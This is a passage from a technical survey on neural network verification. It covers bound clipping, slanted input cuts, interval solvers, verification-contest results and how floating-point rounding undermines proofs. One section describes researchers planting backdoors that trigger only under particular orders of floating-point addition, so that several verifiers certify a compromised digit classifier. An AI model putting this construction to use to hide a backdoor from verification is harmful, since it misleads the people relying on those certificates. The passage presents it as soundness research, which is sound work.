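Once $\beta$ is fixed, each input takes the value at one end of its interval, as in the Lagrangian bound for two-layer networks. The bound is therefore piecewise linear in $\beta$, with a bend wherever some $a_j - \beta g_j$ changes sign. The verifier sorts the bends and picks the one with the lowest bound, which takes time proportional to $n\log n$ for $n$ inputs. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test inside the search, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when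 limited to ten iterations. Their errors were similar.

When the search splits neurons, clipping gets its constraints from the splits. If a branch assumes $z \ge 0$, the neuron's linear upper bound must also be at least 0, which gives an inequality in the inputs. In network B, the split $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ doesn't shrink the square, so relaxed clipping doesn't help. Complete clipping does the calculation shown for β-CROWN and finds that the opposite neuron is inactive, which reduces the number of cases from ten to four. If the verifier also used the output constraint, it would need only two cases, because clipping would prove each branch without the second split.

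### What clipping saves

The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for properties that the verifier proved by splitting inputs. In the relaxed version, the verifier clips after bisecting, as in the steps above.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC, stability of controllers | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
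| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys, database components | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On LSNC, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On NN4Sys, it made the search 80% slower than without clipping. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks. The times for the unclipped verifier appear to come from the 2024 contest, so different hardware may explain part of the savings.

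Harder problems benefit more from clipping. One task was to prove that a neural controller stabilises a simulated quadrotor from anywhere in a large region. Without clipping, the verifier didn't finish within three days. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. For an even larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

Clipping also helps when the search splits neurons. The table shows how many properties each combination proved on the same hardware and the average time per proved property.

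| Method | OVAL22 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20, 29.4 s | 119, 8.2 s | 135, 8.7 s |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22, 28.2 s | 126, 6.6 s | 140, 9.5 s |
| BICCOS | 25, 31.7 s | 121, 8.8 s | 138, 9.7 s |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27, 46.5 s | 131, 8.2 s | 144, 10.5 s |
| Upper limit from attacks | 29 | 168 | 157 |

On the two large benchmarks, adding clipping to β-CROWN yields more proofs than adding BICCOS's cuts, and adding both yields the most. On GenBaB's vision transformer, clipping removed nearly 45% of the subproblems and halved the average time, but the share of proved properties rose only from 59% to 61%.

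### Splitting the input box at an angle

Input splits cut the box parallel to its sides, but a neuron usually changes state along a slanted line. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use slanted cuts instead. Their tool, DCut, computes a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs for an unstable neuron and uses them to create up to three subproblems. The neuron is active where the lower function is at least zero and inactive where the upper function is at most zero. Its state is still undecided in the region between, which is one reason the search isn't guaranteed to end.

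DCut then rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and uses small linear programs over the inputs to find the new box. The rotated box alone may give a loose bound. When both signs are positive in network B, the box allows $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ to equal 2 at the same time, which gives a bound of 4. DCut therefore analyses the network again in the original coordinates, with the neurons' states now known, and gets $2x_1 \le 2$.

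Hjort and Rezine give the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on $[0,1]^2$, computed as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. One slanted cut proves that the output is at most 1, while ordinary bisection never does. Bisection fails only because 1 is the exact maximum, and it would succeed for any higher threshold.

Like HC4, DCut intersects each newly computed neuron interval with the previous one and uses assumptions about a neuron to restrict the inputs. But in DCut these assumptions come only from the splits. DCut compares the output bounds with the forbidden outputs, and never propagates the forbidden outputs back through the network as a constraint.

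DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, a 2018 tool that bisects inputs, in 93.5% of the ACAS Xu instances. In one instance, DCut settled 64 subproblems and ReluVal settled 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the instances, because solving its linear programs takes time. The cuts may not account for the whole reduction in subproblems, since DCut also uses the linear relaxation from Neurify, a later tool than ReluVal.

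### Backward bounds in BernBRS

BernBRS comes closest to branch-and-prune. It takes a set of target outputs and encloses the inputs that lead to them, both from inside and from outside. The networks use polynomial activation functions in a form named after Bernstein, whose coefficients give quick bounds on the polynomial's range. Each round has a forward and a backward part:

1. Compute intervals and linear bounds for all neurons, from the inputs to the outputs.
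2. Use the target to narrow the outputs of the last hidden layer.
3. For each activation that only rises or only falls on its interval, find the pre-activations that can produce the narrowed outputs. Leave the others unchanged.
4. Use these pre-activations to narrow the previous layer's outputs, and continue back to the inputs.
5. Narrow the inputs once more with the linear bound on the whole network.

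The backward sweep in steps 2 to 4 is HC4. It uses the same rule for weighted sums and inverts each activation separately, using bisection because a polynomial has no simple inverse. Step 5 is not part of HC4 and applies the same rule as relaxed clipping. BernBRS also keeps an interval for every neuron in each subproblem, so it can split either neurons or inputs and propagate the effects in both directions. When it splits neurons, it can restrict several at once to the narrow range where most of their values lie. For $p$ neurons, this gives at most $2p+1$ subproblems, compared with up to $3^p$ if it divided every neuron's interval into three independently.

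Albool and Shoukry compared BernBRS with an older method that combines CROWN's linear bounds with input splitting, using image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. Given about the same time, the older method made ten times as many splits but couldn't guarantee the target output for any part of the input box in any of the 108 runs. BernBRS guaranteed it for 2% to 85% of the inputs that truly lead to the target, depending on the network. The result fits the estimate for input splitting, since producing 4,096 equal boxes takes only 12 halvings per box, and the images have at least 784 pixels. The two methods differ in their relaxations, splits and use of contraction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the backward sweep contributes.

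## How do the two kinds of tool compare in tests, and does rounding error spoil the proofs?

Pulina and Tacchella applied the interval-based solver HySAT to neural networks in 2010, and Scheibler and co-workers applied its successor, iSAT3, in 2015. Both solvers combine interval constraint propagation with the search methods of Boolean satisfiability solvers. The networks they tested had a few dozen neurons at most, whereas the largest in the 2026 verification contest has 138 million parameters. Few tests since then have compared an interval solver with the leading verifiers on the same networks.

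### JET against four verifiers

In a test published in July 2026, Tsao and Talbot compared JET, which contracts boxes with HC4 and bisects the inputs, with α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou. NeuralSAT combines the clause learning of satisfiability solvers with bounds on the neurons, PyRAT uses zonotopes, and Marabou combines constraint solving with linear relaxations.

The test used nine of the 100 instances in SAT ReLU, a contest benchmark with known answers. Each tool had five minutes per instance. Tsao and Talbot switched off adversarial attacks in the competing tools, because an attack can find a counterexample before any constraint solving starts.

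Ladner and colleagues explain that each benchmark instance encodes a random Boolean formula as a network with one hidden layer and 2 to 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample needs a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so one exists only if some true-or-false assignment satisfies the formula.

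| Verifier | Counterexamples found | Correct proofs | Wrong "unsat" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

JET gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two small instances, while NeuralSAT solved eight and Marabou six. Both of JET's answers were "sat" rather than "unsat", so the test produced no JET proofs that could have been false. The case for JET's soundness therefore rests on its arithmetic.

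IBEX, an established interval solver, crashed on the networks, and Tsao and Talbot left it out. NeuralSAT's one failure was also a crash, inside its mixed-integer solver.

The settings put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. In the 2025 contest, it used attacks and a mixed-integer solver on this benchmark and made no mistakes. The wrong answers came from its default branch-and-bound with the attacks off. Nine hand-picked instances are also weak evidence of how often any of these tools fails.

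SAT ReLU is unusually sensitive to rounding error because its counterexamples are isolated points. Two ReLUs per input are enough to build a suitable second output, for example

$$y_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{v}\Big(\tfrac12 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-\tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x_i)\Big),$$

which is 0 when all $v$ inputs are 0 or 1 and positive everywhere else in the box. A verifier may discard a box once its lower bound on $y_2$ is above 0. If the box contains a counterexample, the true minimum is exactly 0, so a rounding error of $10^{-8}$ in the wrong direction is enough to cause a false proof. In most robustness queries, counterexamples fill a region, and an error that small would matter only if the worst violation were equally small. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding error, but the test doesn't rule out ordinary programming mistakes.

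The same formula suggests why JET ran out of time. Suppose the search has bisected $k$ of the $v$ inputs. The condition $y_2 \le 0$ requires the ReLU outputs to sum to at least $v/2$, while their upper bounds sum to $v - k/2$. HC4 can therefore force a neuron with upper bound $\tfrac12$ to be at least $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12(v-k)$. This bound is positive only when $k = v$, so the condition doesn't shrink the box until the search has bisected every input. HC4 then shrinks it straight to a corner. In the worst case the search needs $2^v$ boxes, unless the first output rules some out earlier.

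Tsao and Talbot attribute the timeouts to the growing constraint system and the imprecise intervals. They plan to replace the intervals with the kind of bounds most tools competing with JET already use, which keep relations between neurons.

### dReal and neural Lyapunov functions

Interval solvers are more likely to succeed on control problems, which often have only a few inputs. A Lyapunov function proves that a controller returns a system to its resting state. It is zero at that state, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. In 2019, Chang and co-workers trained neural networks as Lyapunov functions and checked these conditions with dReal, an interval solver for nonlinear constraints. dReal answers either "unsat", which proves that no state violates the conditions, or "δ-sat", which means that the constraints describing a violation have a solution if each is loosened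 by a small amount δ.

α,β-CROWN now does this kind of check too, by splitting the input box. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a GPU can process tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extended the verifier to trigonometric functions, which often occur in equations of motion. It compares the tool with the earlier verifiers of Chang's group and of Dai and co-workers, and calls fast bound propagation on GPUs the "key enabler" for its harder problem. This is a qualitative claim, and it doesn't separate the effect of tighter bounds from that of faster hardware.

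The resting state is difficult for both kinds of solver. The decrease the verifier has to prove shrinks to zero there, so nearby boxes need very tight bounds. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* changed α,β-CROWN's search to prioritize cutting boxes at the resting state.

Specialised verifiers sometimes outperform general ones on these problems. *Hyperlyve* (2026) reports that its specialised verifier, which divides the state space along hyperplanes, was faster than α,β-CROWN on every network tested. The verifier took 1,519 seconds to prove the properties of one 80-neuron network, while α,β-CROWN settled none of them in two hours. On a 50-neuron network, α,β-CROWN proved one condition completely and another on seven of eight parts of the state space within two hours.

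α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, so the comparison had to split each query into several problems to avoid a discontinuity at the origin. *Hyperlyve* can exploit the structure of Lyapunov functions, so its advantage may not carry over to other queries.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

No interval constraint solver entered the verification contest in 2025 or 2026, so the contests compare the two approaches only indirectly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2, PyRAT with 1,228.4 and CORA, which uses zonotopes, with 987.2.

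The main track of the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, and a tool could score at most 2,400 points. The table compares six of the tools. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, has 139 properties that at least one tool proved.

| Tool | Main method | Points | Proofs | Proofs on ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch-and-bound | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 139 |
| Vibecheck | Several relaxations, branch-and-bound | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 139 |
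| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch-and-bound | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 139 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with neuron bounds | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 139 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 54 |
| Agate | IBP with input splitting | 0 | 254 | 85 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops. It proved about 27% as many properties as the winner, α,β-CROWN, which suggests that most of α,β-CROWN's proofs depend on splitting the query into cases.

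On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, Agate proved 85 properties with plain intervals and splitting, and SuperSimple proved 54 with much tighter bounds but no splitting. Splitting can therefore compensate for loose intervals when there are few inputs. It didn't on a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins, in which networks with 400 to 800 inputs estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Eight tools each proved 45 properties there, and Agate proved none. The bug that reduced Agate's score to 0 affected only its counterexamples, so its proofs can still be compared with those of the other tools.

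The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was new. Wehbe and Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It ran on every benchmark and had no incorrect results in the main track, where α,β-CROWN had one.

The contest can confirm that a proof is correct only when the benchmark's answers are known. Otherwise, it normally accepts "unsat" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. False proofs can therefore go unnoticed, and a low error count is only limited evidence of soundness.

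### Directed rounding

Single precision keeps 24 binary digits of each number, and double precision keeps 53. By default, a processor rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. This can make bounds unsafe, because a lower bound may be rounded up past the true minimum.

Interval solvers prevent this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the computed interval contains the network's exact output. This rounding is called directed or outward rounding, and JET uses it on both CPUs and GPUs.

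Many other solvers accept solutions that are only approximately correct. Tsao and Talbot gave the mixed-integer solver Gurobi a system of six trigonometric equations and compared its answer with the boxes IBEX returned. For three of the six unknowns, Gurobi's value lay just outside the nearest box. The largest gap was about $3\times10^{-14}$, so an error of this size could spoil a proof only if the property held with almost no margin.

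PyRAT guarantees outward rounding only on a CPU. Its GPU version uses PyTorch, a library that doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction. In Tsao and Talbot's test, the GPU version gave three answers, two of them wrong, and the CPU version gave only one, which was correct. They blame the CPU version's timeouts on frequent changes of the processor's rounding direction, but they don't measure the effect of these changes separately from that of running without a GPU.

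Sound arithmetic can be faster than it was in this test, because a program can avoid most of these changes by always rounding up. The negative of an upper bound on $(-a)+(-b)$ is a lower bound on $a+b$, so both ends of the interval can use the same rounding direction.

For network A, rounding error is tiny compared with precision loss. Computing the output in single precision takes two additions or subtractions in the first layer and one addition at the end, and the total rounding error is below $10^{-6}$. But IBP's upper bound on the output is too high by 2. Outward rounding would widen IBP's interval slightly but wouldn't noticeably affect which properties IBP can prove.

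### Why the order of addition matters

Outward rounding guarantees that a proof holds for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. The program that users run rounds at every step, so it computes a different function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a property correctly proved for the exact network can fail for the program.

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In single precision, the next number after $2^{24}$ is $2^{24}+2$, so $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. Therefore

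$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1 = 1.$$

In double precision, both orders give 1.

A small addition to network A turns this into a false guarantee. Let

$$y' = y + 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}).$$

Over the real numbers, the last two terms cancel, so $y'$ equals $y$ and the property $y' < 2.5$ is true. A program that adds from left to right in single precision gets 0 from the ReLU, so it computes $y+1$. At the input $(1,0)$ it outputs 3, which violates the property.

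Whether a verifier notices depends on its own precision and order of addition. With outward rounding in single precision, the left-to-right order gives

$$[2^{24},\,2^{24}+2] - 2^{24} = [0,2].$$

This contains both possible results, so the verifier's upper bound on $y'$ is at least 3, and the verifier can't prove the property. If it subtracts first, it gets exactly 1 and can then prove $y' < 2.5$. That proof is correct for real numbers but wrong for the deployed program. A verifier that works in double precision would make the same mistake in either order.

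Szász and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the verifier uses the same precision as the deployed program and adds in the same order, its outward-rounded intervals contain both the program's output and the exact output. If the program may add in any order, then for some inputs and some order of addition in the verifier, the verifier's interval misses a possible output. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, counting every grouping. Adding the largest numbers first, whether ranked by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the lowest possible sum. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest sum is NP-hard in general.

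The problem also affects linear bounds and zonotopes. When all inputs are constants, DeepPoly and CROWN have nothing to relax and only add numbers, so they are equivalent to interval arithmetic in whatever order the verifier adds them. Zonotope methods give slightly wider intervals but can still miss a result.

JET's backward propagation can also wrongly exclude inputs because it ignores rounding in the program. Suppose a single-precision program adds $x_1 = 2^{24}$ and $x_2 = 1$ and rounds the sum to $z = 2^{24}$. A solver that treats $z = x_1 + x_2$ as an exact equation infers from $z \le 2^{24}$ and $x_2 = 1$ that $x_1 \le 2^{24}-1$. This inference is correct for real numbers, but it excludes the input the program used. Matching the program's order of addition is therefore enough for IBP but not for HC4, whose backward rules would also have to allow for the program's rounding.

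### Backdoors that depend on the machine

Szász and colleagues built such discrepancies into a classifier for handwritten digits. They added neurons that detect how the machine computes sums and connected them to a backdoor that changes the predicted class. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active.

They tried the backdoors that depend on the order of addition in eight environments, covering two software libraries, CPUs and GPUs, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. In the table, $\omega$ is the smallest number that doesn't change when 1 is added to it, which is $2^{24}$ in single precision and $2^{53}$ in double. A configuration counts as missing a backdoor if it still certified any images as robust.

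| Detector's sum, in its default order | Where the backdoor was active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| $\omega + 1 - \omega$ | At the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Four terms $\omega/4$, then 1, then four terms $-\omega/4$, repeated 15 times | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| 512 terms of $2/512$, then $\omega$, then $-\omega$ | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| 512 ones, then $\omega$, then $-\omega$ | None of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

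The backdoor in the second row was active when PyTorch processed one image at a time on a GPU, but not when it processed ten together. The reverse was true in the other library, Flux, on a CPU. Changing the batch size can therefore alter a network's behaviour even on the same machine.

The verifiers caught that backdoor because intervals computed in the default order already include the dangerous result. In the last row, the default order gives 512, but a program that starts with $\omega$ loses every 1 and gets 0. Almost no order a verifier might use reveals this. None of the eight environments activated the backdoor either, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use.

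These are malicious networks, with weights chosen to make rounding error as large as possible. For an ordinary network, the discrepancy is usually much smaller than the margin of the property, although a proof over real numbers does not guarantee this. The risk is greatest when a verifier checks a network from someone who knows where it will run.

### Covering every order

Szász and colleagues don't propose a verifier that solves the problem. They expect that any solution will need strong assumptions about the environment, because it would otherwise take too much computation. For the order of addition alone, this seems too pessimistic. A verifier doesn't need the exact lowest and highest sums, only safe limits on them, and numerical analysis provides a simple one. When a program adds $n$ numbers $s_1,\dots,s_n$, rounding to nearest and without overflow, its result differs from the exact sum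 by at most

$$(n-1)\,u\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i|,$$

whatever the order, where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision and $2^{-53}$ in double.

A verifier could widen each neuron's interval by this amount, plus a similar term for the multiplications. In the last row of the table, $n$ is 514 and the limit is about 1,026. The exact sum is 512, so the widened interval runs from about $-514$ to 1,538 and contains the dangerous value 0. Widening the intervals takes roughly one more matrix product per layer.

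Allowing for rounding error makes the bounds somewhat less precise. For a neuron with 1,024 inputs in single precision, the limit on this error is about 0.006% of the sum of the absolute values of its terms. This is small for one layer, but the added width passes through the later layers and can grow like any other interval width.

The method still requires the verifier to know the lowest precision the program uses. It also doesn't cover software that computes convolutions by an algorithm whose intermediate results don't appear in the original formula. A guarantee for a deployed network therefore has to specify the number format and the algorithm, even if it allows any order of addition.

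### When a counterexample depends on the hardware

The same problem arose in the 2025 contest without any malicious networks. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. They therefore scored the contest twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to $10^{-6}$.

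α,β-CROWN won both times, and the only change in the ranking was that NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, swapped positions. But the tolerance turned 12 of NeuralSAT's "unsat" answers, 18 of CORA's, 19 of NNV's and 2 of PyRAT's from correct to incorrect. Some of these answers may have been right about the exact property, because the tolerance makes the property harder to satisfy.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it on a CPU in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by up to $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against other tools' proofs.

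This makes the results reproducible, but the program can still differ from the exact network. A verifier that is right about the real-number network could still lose 150 points because of a counterexample that exists only in the reference program's arithmetic.

### Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples

Most benchmarks can't expose a false proof unless some tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks with planted counterexamples that common attacks fail to find. A verifier that returns "unsat" on such an instance must be wrong, even if every other tool returns "unknown". The benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers. The 2026 contest included a version with 60 instances, some with planted counterexamples.

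Planted counterexamples can reveal rounding errors and programming mistakes, but they can't show that a verifier is sound in general. A verifier can pass every one of these tests and still fail on a network with a smaller margin or a different type of layer.

Another option is to check each proof separately. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the contest, which would then require a proof with every "unsat" answer. A small checking program with outward rounding could confirm the result without relying on the verifier's code. This would guarantee the result for the deployed network only if the checker also accounted for the deployed program's rounding.
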